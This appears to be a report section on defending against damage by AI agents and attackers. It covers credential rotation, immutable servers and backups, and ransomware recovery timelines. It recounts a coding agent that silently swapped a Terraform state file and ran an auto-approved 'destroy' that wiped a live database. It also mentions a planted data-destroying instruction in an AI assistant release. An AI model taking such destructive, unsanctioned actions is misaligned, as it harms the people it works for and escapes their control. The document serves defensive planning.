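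During an intrusion, leaving a stolen credential active may be worse than causing an outage by revoking it. In November 2026, an attack by AI agents exposed live tokens belonging to all users of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The company shut down several services in response, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). Staff can usually end a deliberate outage by fixing the connection, but they can't retrieve data that an intruder copies in the meantime. An organization should therefore revoke a stolen administrator key before repairing the connections that depend on it. If a key is low-risk and shows no sign of theft, the old and new versions can overlap.

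Some services, including AWS, let staff deactivate a key before deleting it, so they can reactivate it if something important stops working. This is much safer than deleting the key immediately, but reactivating a stolen key also lets the thief back in. Staff also need an emergency account, with its credential kept offline, in case a mistake in the identity service locks everybody out.

Software that can automatically replace every credential can also read or disable most of them, so its account is one of the first to protect. An agent with broad permissions shouldn't be able to use that account.

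### What a drill should measure

A drill can reveal problems that a written plan doesn't, such as a forgotten credential or a supplier's request limit. The timing needs to run until the last old credential stops working, because an intruder can keep using stolen credentials until staff revoke them, even if new ones have been issued. Timing the identity services and signing keys separately is also useful, because an intruder who holds those can undo the rest of the work.

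The organization should record what broke, how long each repair took and how many credentials people had to replace by hand. In the example of 5,000 credentials, the manual share determined whether replacement took a week of continuous work or a day.

Testing every old credential on the list shows whether revocation worked, but it can't reveal credentials missing from the list. To estimate the miss rate, the team can hide harmless credentials beforehand in places where real ones accumulate, such as chat messages, build images and old scripts. If the team finds 48 out of 50, its miss rate is around 4%, which would leave 200 of 5,000 real credentials in place. Finding all 50 would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the miss rate is as low as one in a thousand. To be 95% confident of that, the team would have to hide about 3,000 and find them all.

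Rotating every credential in live systems for practice could cause outages. A company can instead practice rotating one class of credentials at a time, or make routine rotation frequent enough to serve as practice. After its breach, CircleCI planned to rotate its customers' tokens automatically on a regular basis. But partial drills don't test whether staff can rotate all the classes together in the right order, so the company should also rehearse the whole sequence in a test environment.

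The most relevant drill for a company about to give an agent broad permissions is a smaller one, in which staff stop the agent, list every credential it could have read, and time how long it takes until none of them works.

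## Servers that are replaced instead of repaired, and backups that cannot be deleted

Rotating credentials can shut out an intruder, but it doesn't undo changes the intruder or an agent has already made. Staff can look for changes to a server and reverse them one by one, or they can discard the server and start another from a known image. Organizations with immutable infrastructure always replace the server, even for routine updates. They can do this because the important data is stored elsewhere, and that data needs its own protection.

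### How a change reaches a server

Suppose the ferry company's agent has to update an encryption library on all 28 servers. If staff maintained the servers by hand, the agent would log in to each one and install the new version. With immutable infrastructure, nobody logs in, and the update takes these steps:

1. The agent edits a text file that describes what a server should contain and proposes the edit in the company's code repository. Engineers call this practice infrastructure as code. The files can describe networks and databases too.
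2. An engineer reads the changed lines and accepts them.
3. A build service creates a new image from the file and runs automated tests on it.
4. If the tests pass, the build service computes the image's digest and signs it with a private key.
5. The deployment system checks the signature with the matching public key and starts new servers from the image. Once they respond properly, it sends passengers' requests to them and deletes the old servers.
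6. The old image stays in the registry, the store from which servers fetch images. To return to it, staff change the file back and deploy again.

Checking the signature detects an image that somebody swapped in the registry after the build. This works best if the deployment file identifies the image by its digest, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image, perhaps an old one with a valid signature and a known flaw. A valid signature proves only that the build service made the image, not that its contents are safe.

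Some settings, such as the address of the database, have to come from outside the image. *Immutable Server* (2013) advises keeping them few and testing changes to them. Staff also need to keep old versions of these settings, because an old image may not work with new ones. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), which describes a system for verified rollbacks, therefore requires an image and its configuration to be rolled back together.

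### Servers patched by hand

An engineer might raise a memory limit on one server to end an outage and forget to record the change. *Phoenix Server* (2012) calls such unrecorded changes configuration drift. After a few years of such changes, nobody dares to replace the server because nobody knows everything that keeps it working. Fowler (2013), in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, compares such a system to a house of cards.

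Some tools reduce drift by regularly reapplying the official configuration to a running server, but they correct only the parts they are set up to manage. If an agent adds a scheduled job in a folder the tool doesn't cover, the job stays, whereas a new server built from the image wouldn't have it. Companies can also run software that compares live servers with the files and reports any difference. Before discarding a server that has drifted, staff should check whether the change was a useful fix, like the memory limit, and if so, add it to the file. Otherwise the new server will have the same outage.

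The idea developed in 2012 and 2013. *Phoenix Server* proposed destroying and rebuilding servers at regular intervals, and Thoughtworks was recommending the approach by October 2012 (*Immutable servers*). *Immutable Server* went further by proposing that servers never be modified after launch, and named Netflix as a company that already worked this way. Fowler's post followed ten days later. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits that post with the term "immutable infrastructure" but adds that no rigorous definition exists.

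A company can describe its infrastructure as immutable while still letting people log in to servers and change them. *Models for server updates* says that changing servers only when a specific need arises still seems to be the most common approach, even among people who use automation tools. One reason may be that replacement is slow for small jobs. Akamai, which sells cloud services, lists as a drawback that even a quick fix requires a full redeployment. A readiness check should determine whether anyone, including an agent, can change a live server directly.

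### What replacement offers an organization with agents

An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could make 360 changes to a server in an hour, and staff would have to reconstruct them from logs. If every change must go through the repository, staff can read exactly which lines changed, when, and who proposed and accepted them. Developers interviewed for *The Making of Cloud Applications* (2014) said that immutable infrastructure made it much easier to see what was happening in their systems. Only four of them used the term, so the evidence is limited, but the mechanism is plausible.

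HashiCorp's *Autonomous infrastructure* puts infrastructure as code at the base of seven layers it considers necessary for agents. HashiCorp sells Terraform, a leading tool for this, and offers no measurements to support its argument. The argument also depends partly on people reading proposed changes, but users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests. Even so, if an engineer accepts a bad change without reading it, the record shows what to reverse.

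Replacement also removes any program that an intruder has left on a server. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (2019) proposes replacing servers continuously, without waiting for signs of an intrusion. On the slowest cloud service it tested, replacing one server took about ten minutes. At that rate, a company could replace 432 servers one after another in 72 hours, and the ferry company could replace its 28 in 4 hours and 40 minutes. The paper compares the 72 hours with the median of 99 days that intruders stayed in a victim's systems in 2016. Today's median is 14 days, so the gain is smaller but still considerable.

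Replacing a server doesn't keep out an intruder who has a stolen credential or knows of a flaw that is also in the new image, as happened with OpenAI's rebuilt package service.

### Does replacement shorten recovery?

IBM, a vendor, claims in *What is immutable infrastructure?* that teams can restore an earlier version "in minutes". Small applications may take less time. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* measured rollbacks on three test workloads, and each took about 20 seconds. Cryptographic checks of the old version added less than a second.

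Those 20 seconds don't include noticing the fault or deciding what to do. If detection takes 37 minutes, the median in New Relic's survey, cutting redeployment from ten minutes to 20 seconds shortens a 47-minute outage by only about a fifth.

Surveys cover whole recoveries, but they can't separate the effect of replacement from everything else a company does well. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analyzed more than 9,200 responses. The two practices most correlated with fast recovery were monitoring and keeping everything needed for production under version control. Puppet Labs attributes the version control result to teams being able to redeploy the last good state. That is plausible, but teams with thorough version control probably also have more experienced staff.

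The survey ratios are also unstable. DORA's *State of DevOps 2015* (2015), from a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, found that high performers recovered 168 times faster than low performers. A year later, Puppet and DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report* (2016) put the figure at 24 times. Companies can hardly have changed that much in a year. Harvey's *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026) reports that the measures have changed in name, definition and scope since 2014. This makes it risky to compare early results with recent ones.

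In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 21% said they usually recovered from a failed change in under an hour, while about 43% said they needed a day or more. The question covered patches and quick fixes as well as rollbacks, so the answers don't show which was faster. AI's benefit to team performance was larger for teams that used rollback more often, but DORA found that relying on rollback "does not directly reduce instability". DORA describes its results as comparisons and warns against reading them as effects.

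*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) also reports faster recovery, using more recent data from the software-building service CircleCI. That data measures recovery from failed automated checks on code, not from outages that affected customers.

No public study appears to have compared recovery times for replaced and hand-repaired servers with the same faults. The closest is an older study of restarts, *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, in which restarting one faulty component instead of the whole server process cut the downtime that users noticed by a factor of 4.5. This supports building systems from small parts, but a restart, unlike replacement, leaves altered files in place.

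A company has to measure how long its own recovery takes. The Conversation's *The fire drill* describes a team that had scripts for rebuilding its systems and expected the rebuild to take 30 minutes. The scripts and instructions were out of date, and the rebuild took two days.

### The Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club

Terraform reads files that describe the cloud resources an organization wants and compares them with a state file, which records the resources Terraform already manages. The "plan" command lists the differences, "apply" makes the changes, and "destroy" deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

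On the evening of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online school DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. By about 11 p.m., the agent had deleted the live system behind the school's courses. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives the fullest account.

Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them apart. The state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, was still on an old computer, so Terraform began creating the whole platform again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

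While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current one with it without Grigorev noticing. The agent then gave up on deleting the duplicates individually and proposed running "destroy", calling this "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this was sensible and let it continue. But the state file now listed the live platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network, server cluster and load balancers. Terraform normally shows what it will delete and waits for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval.

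The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Grigorev paid for a better support plan, and AWS staff found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his console. The database was restored about 24 hours after the deletion, with two and a half years of coursework. Meanwhile, Grigorev had rebuilt the rest of the platform fairly quickly with Terraform, whose files could recreate the servers and network but not the 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers. As at PocketOS, the owner got the data back only because the provider held a copy he couldn't see.

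Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev also takes the blame for leaving too much to the agent and never fully testing a restore. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that Grigorev covers Terraform in the school's own courses, so inexperience doesn't explain the accident.

Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally. The database also has deletion protection, which prevents AWS from deleting it until somebody turns the protection off. That would probably have stopped this agent, but an agent that can change the setting could get past it. Keeping the two projects in separate AWS accounts and giving the agent a credential for only one would have been stronger protection.

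### Agents in the deployment pipeline

Immutable infrastructure moves authority from individual servers to the control plane, where the deployment pipeline runs. An agent that makes a bad repair by hand may break one server, but if it puts the same mistake in the image, the deployment system copies it to all 28. The company can limit the damage by replacing one server first and watching it for half an hour, though this will catch a crash more reliably than a hidden backdoor.

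An attacker can use the same route. *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026) describes a release of Amazon's coding assistant Q that went out with a planted instruction to destroy data. The extension had 964,000 installations. AWS traced the incident to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the build configuration, and only a syntax error in the planted text prevented the damage. A signature on the release would presumably have been valid, since the release came from the official pipeline.

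Rollback also depends on the repository and the registry surviving. HYCU, which sells backups, told Smith that it had cataloged more than 30 ways to lose or corrupt repository data. It attributes five of them to agents, such as a clean-up agent that deletes branches because they look stale, or a migration agent that rewrites the history of a dozen repositories at once. HYCU's head of research and development in India concedes that nearly all the mechanisms are old. Still, if an agent can rewrite the repository's history and delete earlier images from the registry, staff may have nothing to return to, so the repository and the registry both need backups that the agent cannot reach.

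An agent can do most infrastructure work by proposing changes. It shouldn't be able to approve them, edit the review rules, use the signing key directly or delete old images. With Terraform, the agent could run "plan" with a read-only account, and a separate pipeline could apply the result. The pipeline could accept routine plans by rule and wait for a person's approval only when a plan deletes a database or disk.

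The pipeline has to check the plan itself because a command named "apply" can also delete things. For instance, renaming a database in the files can lead Terraform to delete the old one and create an empty one under the new name.

### Backups that nobody can delete

The request that deleted the DataTalks.Club database also deleted its snapshots, so they were of little use. An immutable backup would have survived that request. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends such backups in its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*. The guidance deals with criminals who destroy backups, but a storage service handles an agent's delete command the same way as a criminal's.

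Retention locks have two modes, which the technology site Defined Tech describes for the storage company Backblaze. A user with special permission can override a lock in "governance" mode, but nobody, including Backblaze, can override one in "compliance" mode. Only compliance mode fully protects backups from an agent that might find an administrator's key. However, a company that accidentally uses it to lock the wrong files for ten years will have to keep paying to store them.

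Keeping old versions of files is weaker than either lock. Grigorev turned on this feature for the new backups, but users with the right permission can still delete the versions, according to the security site Hive Security. The site suggests testing a lock by trying to delete a backup with administrator credentials. A company should run this test on a copy it doesn't need.

A company that can't lock its backups can delay their deletion. With soft deletion, a deleted backup is hidden but can be recovered for a while. The service can also wait before carrying out a deletion request, or require approval through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a named person. These delays work only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a backup at 6 p.m. on Friday and the undo period is 48 hours, the backup is gone by Sunday evening, before most staff return. The NCSC therefore wants alerts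 that still reach people when the company's own systems are down.

Storing backups in a separate account keeps them out of reach of the credentials that control the live system. Microsoft's *Secure your backups, not just your data* says that Azure's backup service stores backups outside the customer's subscription. A company can set up something similar itself, using a backup program that has permission to add copies but not delete them.

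Offline copies are kept on a disk or tape that staff disconnect, so no command can reach them. They are usually older than online copies and slower to restore, and they are exposed whenever somebody connects them to make a new copy. The NCSC blog post *Offline backups in an online world* (James L, 2019) adds that staff should make backups frequently and test them regularly.

An intruder can make backups unusable without touching them, by deleting the encryption key needed to read them or the company accounts needed to log in and retrieve them. The NCSC suggests printing the master key and keeping it in a safe, and agreeing with the backup provider on a passphrase that staff can use by phone.

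### Short retention and faithful copies of bad data

Suppose the ferry company keeps seven nightly backups attached to its database and keeps copies of them in a separate account, also for seven days. It locks another nightly copy for 30 days, and each month it makes an offline copy that it keeps for a year.

| What the agent does | Attached backups | Separate account | Locked copies | Offline copies |
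|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the database and everything attached to it | Lost | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Uses a key that controls both accounts | Lost | Lost | Survive | Survive |
| Writes wrong fares for 45 days before anyone notices | All have wrong fares | All have wrong fares | All have wrong fares | One from 45 to 76 days ago has the right fares |

A locked backup also preserves any wrong fares saved in it. In the last case, staff would restore the fares from the offline disk and the bookings from last night's backup, so that they wouldn't lose 45 days of sales. They can do this only if they know which data the agent changed.

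A company can allow for slow detection without storing every nightly copy for a year by keeping a few backups much longer than the rest. The NCSC's example is to keep daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. A company that discovers an intruder after 14 days then still has about 16 daily backups from before the break-in. If discovery takes 122 days, the median for espionage, only monthly backups remain from before the break-in, and the newest of them could be 153 days old.

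Undo features in online office software often have shorter limits. Smith lists 93 days for SharePoint, 60 for Jira and 15 for Salesforce. HYCU argues that agents can fill a recycle bin before the period ends, because an agent that touches 50 records a minute makes 72,000 changes a day. HYCU has a commercial interest in this argument. Its stronger point is that a recycle bin holds only deleted items, so it doesn't help when an agent overwrites a record.

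Keeping a fixed number of backups is riskier still. If the ferry company kept only its last seven, an agent could get every good one deleted by starting seven new backups in an hour. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead.

Restoring an old backup can also undo security work. A database backed up before a mass password change may contain the old passwords, including those a thief copied, so staff have to replace them again before reconnecting the database.

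## How long organizations take to recover from ransomware

A backup that nobody can delete preserves a company's data, but the company can't do business normally until staff have restored that data to working systems. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals use malicious software to encrypt an organization's files and demand money for the key.

In a typical attack, criminals get in with a stolen password or through a software flaw, obtain administrator rights, copy valuable data and look for the backups. Then they encrypt as many machines as they can at once. The victim loses its files and can no longer trust its accounts and servers. Ransomware often forces whole organizations to rebuild, which few other events do. The backup company Rubrik counted 16,953 publicly reported incidents between January and October 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *How Long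 Does Ransomware Recovery Take?*). Listed companies usually tell investors what a serious attack cost, and some public bodies publish long reviews of attacks on them, but no comparable records exist for damage by AI agents.

### When a recovery is over

A company can truthfully give several recovery times for the same ransomware attack, depending on what it counts as recovery. Suppose criminals encrypt all 28 of a ferry company's servers. On day 4, staff put tickets back on sale through a temporary website. By day 19, bookings, refunds and payroll run at their usual pace. The old sales-report system returns on day 95.

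The first critical service came back on day 4, so customers could again get something the company exists to provide. Normal operations resumed on day 19, when staff could handle the usual amount of work without workarounds. Full restoration came on day 95, when every system had been either restored or deliberately retired. News reports often confuse these three milestones, and companies tend to announce the earliest.

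### Marks & Spencer, Jaguar Land Rover and Asahi

Marks & Spencer, a British food and clothing retailer, disconnected its warehouse systems after an attack in April 2025. Its stores stayed open, but it stopped taking clothing orders online for seven weeks, as Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026) reports. Home delivery resumed in June, and store pickup of online orders resumed in early August. In November, more than six months after the attack, the company's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) described "practically all" operational systems as recovered.

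Marks & Spencer's stores were open, but staff had to allocate food to them by hand and threw away or discounted more of it. Food sales rose 7.8% in those six months, yet the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. Online sales of clothing, home and beauty products fell 42.9%. The company blames the slow recovery in clothing partly on the complexity of the systems that move its stock. It had also temporarily cut off outside suppliers' access to its systems and brought in specialist teams in the UK to help with repairs.

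The attack on M&S cost £131.3 million in direct expenses over the financial year, and insurance paid £100 million. *How M&S responds to its cyber-attack could have a serious impact* (Tuncdogan, 2025) cites an estimate of £300 million for the total reduction in profits, which includes the effect of lost sales.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, calls its September 2025 attack a cyber incident and hasn't described it as ransomware in its results, but its recovery looked much like recovery from ransomware. Bloomberg's *Jaguar Land Rover Hit by Cyberattack That Roils Production* (2025) reported on September 2 that JLR had shut down its own systems. About three weeks later, JLR could again pay suppliers, register vehicles and ship spare parts, according to Informist's *Tata Motors arm JLR partially resumes operations post cyber attack* (2025). Restoring these functions first made sense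 because JLR could then sell cars it had already built.

The factories took longer to recover. Just Auto reports that manufacturing stopped for five weeks, and FilingReader's *JLR resumes production, boosts supplier payments after cyber attack* (2025) dates the first restarts to October 8. In November, JLR (2025) reported that production was back to normal. The attack had directly cost it £196 million. JLR lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items in the quarter, though US tariffs also contributed to that loss. It arranged £3.5 billion in extra credit.

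Those figures record only the company's own losses and leave out suppliers that could not sell their parts. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that the UK insurance industry set up to measure such events, used a model to estimate in October 2025 that the attack had cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations.

The Japanese brewer Asahi found encrypted files at about 7 a.m. on September 29, 2025, and disconnected its network four hours later. Asahi's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the intruder had broken in about ten days earlier, taken administrator rights and explored the servers, mostly after business hours. Factories restarted a week after the attack, according to Just Drinks (2026), but staff had to process orders by hand. Electronic ordering returned on December 2 and 3, nine weeks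 after the attack. Deliveries reached their normal speed by February 2026, but Asahi had still not restored its full range of products.

Asahi had usable backups, so data loss doesn't explain the nine weeks. It cut the links between about 300 sites, suspended its backup system to protect the copies, had outside experts examine each system, and reconnected only those that passed. According to inside.beer's *Japan* (2025), the company moved cautiously to avoid spreading the malware to its business partners. From October to December, its soft drink sales were about 70% of the previous year's. A faster restart would have saved money, but Asahi might have had to start again if it had missed one infected server.

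### A hospital and a device maker in 2026

The University of Mississippi Medical Center recovered from a February 2026 ransomware attack much faster than the University of Vermont Medical Center recovered from an attack in 2020. The Mississippi attack disabled the hospital's patient records system, phones and email. News From The States reports that staff used paper charts for nine days, some for the first time in their careers. The clinics reopened on March 2, once staff could read patient records again (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The Vermont hospital lost its records system for 28 days, about three times as long, in an attack that cost about $65 million.

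The March 2026 attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, involved no ransom and apparently no malware. The attackers erased the company's computers and phones using Microsoft Intune, the tool Stryker's administrators use to manage them (Cybersecurity Dive). An Iran-backed group called Handala claimed responsibility. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported the next day that the company had found no sign of malware or ransomware and believed the damage was confined to its internal Microsoft systems.

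Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, said the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. Handala claimed more than 200,000 systems and devices, but it had reason to exaggerate. Electronic ordering and most manufacturing were back by late March, and 29 days after the attack, on April 9, Stryker told regulators that its manufacturing network was fully operational (MassDevice, 2026). First-quarter revenue was just over $6 billion, against the $6.35 billion analysts expected (Medical Device Network, 2026), although Stryker hoped to make up the lost business later in the year.

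### Recovery times compared

There are detailed accounts of four older attacks. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost most of its computers in 2017 to NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files. Ireland's public health service, the HSE, lost its systems nationwide in 2021. Ransomware hit the British Library in 2023. In 2024, criminals encrypted the systems of Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical claims and payments in the US.

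| Organization and date of attack | First critical service back | Normal operations | Full restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 27, 2017 | Several days | About two weeks for most ports and staff | Close to two months |
| HSE, May 14, 2021 | Varied by hospital | No single date; about half of applications were back after a month | 99% of applications after 130 days |
| British Library, October 28, 2023 | 11 weeks (searchable catalogue) | Not reached by March 2024 | Planned as an 18-month program |
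| Change Healthcare, February 21, 2024 | About two weeks (pharmacy claims) | Weeks to months, depending on the service | About nine months |
| Marks & Spencer, April 2025 | Seven weeks (online home delivery) | August at the earliest | More than six months for "practically all" operational systems |
| JLR, around September 1, 2025 | Just over three weeks (parts and vehicle registration) | By mid-November | No date given |
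| Asahi, September 29, 2025 | One week (factories), nine weeks (electronic orders) | By February 2026 | Not reached by February 18, 2026 |
| Mississippi medical center, February 2026 | Nine days (patient records) | From March 2 | No date given |
| Stryker, March 11, 2026 | By late March (electronic ordering) | At most 29 days | No date given |

Several organizations never announced a full restoration, perhaps because it is hard to tell when the last system is back and customers have stopped asking by then. The table also can't be used to estimate the average recovery time, because these attacks are famous for having gone badly, and a company that restored everything over a weekend would seldom make the news.

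### Identity comes back first

A restored server is of little use if nobody can log in to it. Ransomware groups usually take over Active Directory, Microsoft's login software, because it gives them access to the organization's other systems.

Maersk almost lost its company directory to the NotPetya malware. Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, describes how the malware wiped all but one of the roughly 150 servers, called domain controllers, that stored the directory. The servers copied their data to each other, which protected Maersk if any one of them failed but not if they all failed at once. Staff found the intact server in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. The connection was too slow to send the data to England, so employees carried a disk there by plane. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days,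 according to its chairman. Without the power cut, it would have had to recreate the directory from whatever other records it could find.

Few companies seem to have planned how they would recover from ransomware. Mascellino (2026), in *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware*, summarizes the records of Fenix24, an incident-response firm that has handled more than 500 ransomware recoveries. Of its clients, 99.2% had no documented plan for recovering their identity systems, and 94% had connected their backup systems to the same directory the attackers seized, so someone with stolen administrator rights could log in to the backups too.

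Responders spent roughly ten of the first 48 hours getting one login service clean enough to trust. Getting a minimal set of systems running then took at least another 72 hours. Most clients had aimed to recover within 24 to 48 hours. Only four of more than 800 came close, and they restored only part of their business in that time.

### Backups that survive and still don't help

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in 2024 that the ransomware attack that took down Change Healthcare's live systems had also locked up the older backup systems Change had built before UnitedHealth bought it. The parts of Change that ran in the cloud came back online much sooner than those in its own data centers. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and still had to rebuild much of the technology from scratch. The attack cost the company about $3.1 billion in 2024.

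According to the British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the library held secure copies of its digital collections but had no working infrastructure on which to restore them, because the attackers had destroyed servers.

In 38% of its cases where backups survived the attack intact or nearly intact, Fenix24 found that they still couldn't support the recovery. Some were too old, partial or corrupt, and restoring others would have taken longer than rebuilding the system. Some were labeled "immutable" although the hardware couldn't enforce immutability.

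The amount of data can also slow a restore. Moving 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 222 hours, or more than nine days. Fenix24's clients had networks too slow for the recovery in 38% of cases. A company can calculate this minimum time from its data volume and connection speed, which it already knows, so this delay should be among the easiest to foresee.

### Dependencies and old software

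None of Fenix24's clients had a full record of which applications they ran and what each depended on. Partial records were often in a database that went down with everything else. Staff then learned about dependencies by switching on one system and finding that it needed another.

PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found that Ireland's national health service, the HSE, had no complete central list of its applications showing which ones patients needed most, so staff had to set priorities during the emergency. The HSE also had more than 30,000 computers running Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting for most customers in 2020, so restoring them unchanged would have restored their weaknesses too.

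After its ransomware attack, the British Library could not restore many of its older programs in their previous form, because the supplier no longer supported them or they wouldn't run on secure modern servers. The library had to replace them, which meant choosing new software, moving the data and changing how staff worked. This is much of the reason its recovery plan ran for 18 months.

### Evidence and permission to reconnect

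Investigators want to preserve encrypted servers because the disks may show how the intruder got in and what was stolen, but staff want to erase the servers and reuse them. A company with enough spare storage can copy the disks first and then reuse the servers. In 82% of Fenix24's cases, there wasn't enough storage to restore data without overwriting evidence.

Investigation may cause less of the delay than it seems. Quinn reports that in Rubrik's data, 68% of forensic findings were available within 48 hours of detection, but only 32% of organizations had recovered within two weeks. However, a few late findings can hold up a restart if they concern whether the intruder still has a way in.

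Customers and suppliers also have to agree to reconnect. When Change Healthcare restored services, many hospitals and insurers wanted proof that the connection was safe before reconnecting. Stryker published letters telling its partners that investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the partners' systems. A recovery plan that ends when the company's own servers work will therefore underestimate the recovery time for any service that depends on outside connections.

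### The free key in Ireland

The HSE case shows that getting files back is only a small part of recovery. An employee opened a malicious attachment on March 18, 2021, and a criminal group called Conti spent eight weeks in the network before encrypting it on May 14. Six days later, the group published the decryption key without being paid. The health service might have recovered in days if encryption had been the only problem.

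Even with the decryption key from the attackers, Ireland's Health Service Executive, which was hit in May 2021, took until September 21 to decrypt all of its servers and restore 1,075 of 1,087 applications. Staff first had to check that the key was genuine and the criminals' software was safe to run. They then had to decrypt each server, remove anything the intruders had left, install missing security updates, test the applications and reconnect them in an order that worked. Hospitals also had to enter weeks of paper records into the restored systems.

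But PwC concluded that the recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key. Some data might also have stayed lost, because the HSE had copied its backup systems to offline tape only periodically. Buying a key can therefore make sense for a victim with poor backups, but most of the recovery work would remain.

### What the surveys measure

The security company Sophos runs what is probably the best-known annual survey of ransomware victims. For its report *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries between January and March 2026. All worked at organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Sixteen percent reported a full recovery in less than a day, 55% within a week and 83% within a month. A minority took months, which raised the average to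 three weeks.

The 55% who recovered within a week include victims of every kind of attack, even the 44% in which the criminals failed to encrypt anything, which may partly explain why the figure looks much better than the famous cases. If all the victims in that 44% recovered within a week, the remaining 11 percentage points come from the 56% whose data was encrypted, so only about a fifth of that group recovered that quickly. The real share is presumably somewhat higher, since clearing out an intruder can take weeks even without encryption. The 55% figure is still a poor forecast for an organization whose data has been encrypted.

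*The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (Sophos, 2026) reports that 53% of US organizations recovered within a week while 24% took much longer, which suggests two separate groups. *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of large companies recovered within a week and the average recovery took just under three weeks, but the very largest companies took longest.

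Rubrik's figures are less encouraging, with a median recovery time of 20 days and 28% of organizations needing more than six weeks. These times presumably come from the recoveries that Rubrik handled or observed, not from all 16,953 public incidents. Organizations with small problems are less likely to call in a specialist, so such a sample leans toward difficult cases, as does Fenix24's. Sophos's figures have a different bias because IT leaders are describing their own performance.

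Backups are now the most common way to get encrypted data back. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Only 2% recovered nothing, so at least 16% must have both used backups and paid, which suggests that backups alone often weren't enough.

The 2026 report gives no rate for damaged backups. In a 2024 study of 2,974 victims, Sophos found that attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases and succeeded in 57% of those attempts. Of the victims whose backups were not compromised, 46% recovered within a week, compared with 26% of those whose backups were. Attackers skilled enough to compromise backups probably did more damage elsewhere too, so the loss of backups may not explain the whole difference. Rubrik found attempts to log in to backup consoles in at least 7% of its recovery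 cases, far below Sophos's 94%. Rubrik counted only the login attempts it could find, while Sophos relied on what victims believed had happened.

All three companies sell protection or recovery services, but academic research provides a partial check on their figures. Neprash and colleagues (2022), in *JAMA Health Forum*, compiled data on 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021. They found evidence of disruption lasting more than two weeks in 8.6% of the attacks, and about one in five organizations reported restoring data from backups. Both figures are probably too low because providers don't have to publish this information.

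*Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), a later working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, avoids that problem by using Medicare billing records instead of victims' accounts. The number of patients a hospital treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week of an attack and took about three weeks to return to normal. A hospital treating its usual number of patients may still be repairing computers, so this measures recovery only from the outside. But the researchers had no product to sell, and their finding lends some support to the estimates of around three weeks.

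Security leaders' confidence is a poor guide to how well their organizations will recover. Petri's *Most Organizations Fail to Fully Recover After Ransomware Attacks* reports on a 2026 survey by the backup company Veeam, in which security leaders were highly confident that they could recover, but most victims had failed to restore all their data.

### An outage without an attacker

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how much of the recovery delay would remain without a break-in. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, it sent customers a small configuration file that made the software try to read 21 values when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value crashed the whole computer, which crashed again each time it restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed.

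CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Nobody had stolen credentials or touched the backups, the cause was public within hours, and the repair was to delete one file. But many machines crashed before they could download the correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had also crashed. On July 29, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows sensors were online again.

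Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other US airlines with the same fault recovered sooner. After Delta's crew-assignment system restarted, it took a long time to catch up because pilots and cabin crews were no longer where its records placed them. Delta estimated its losses at $500 million.

### Whether the evidence applies to agents

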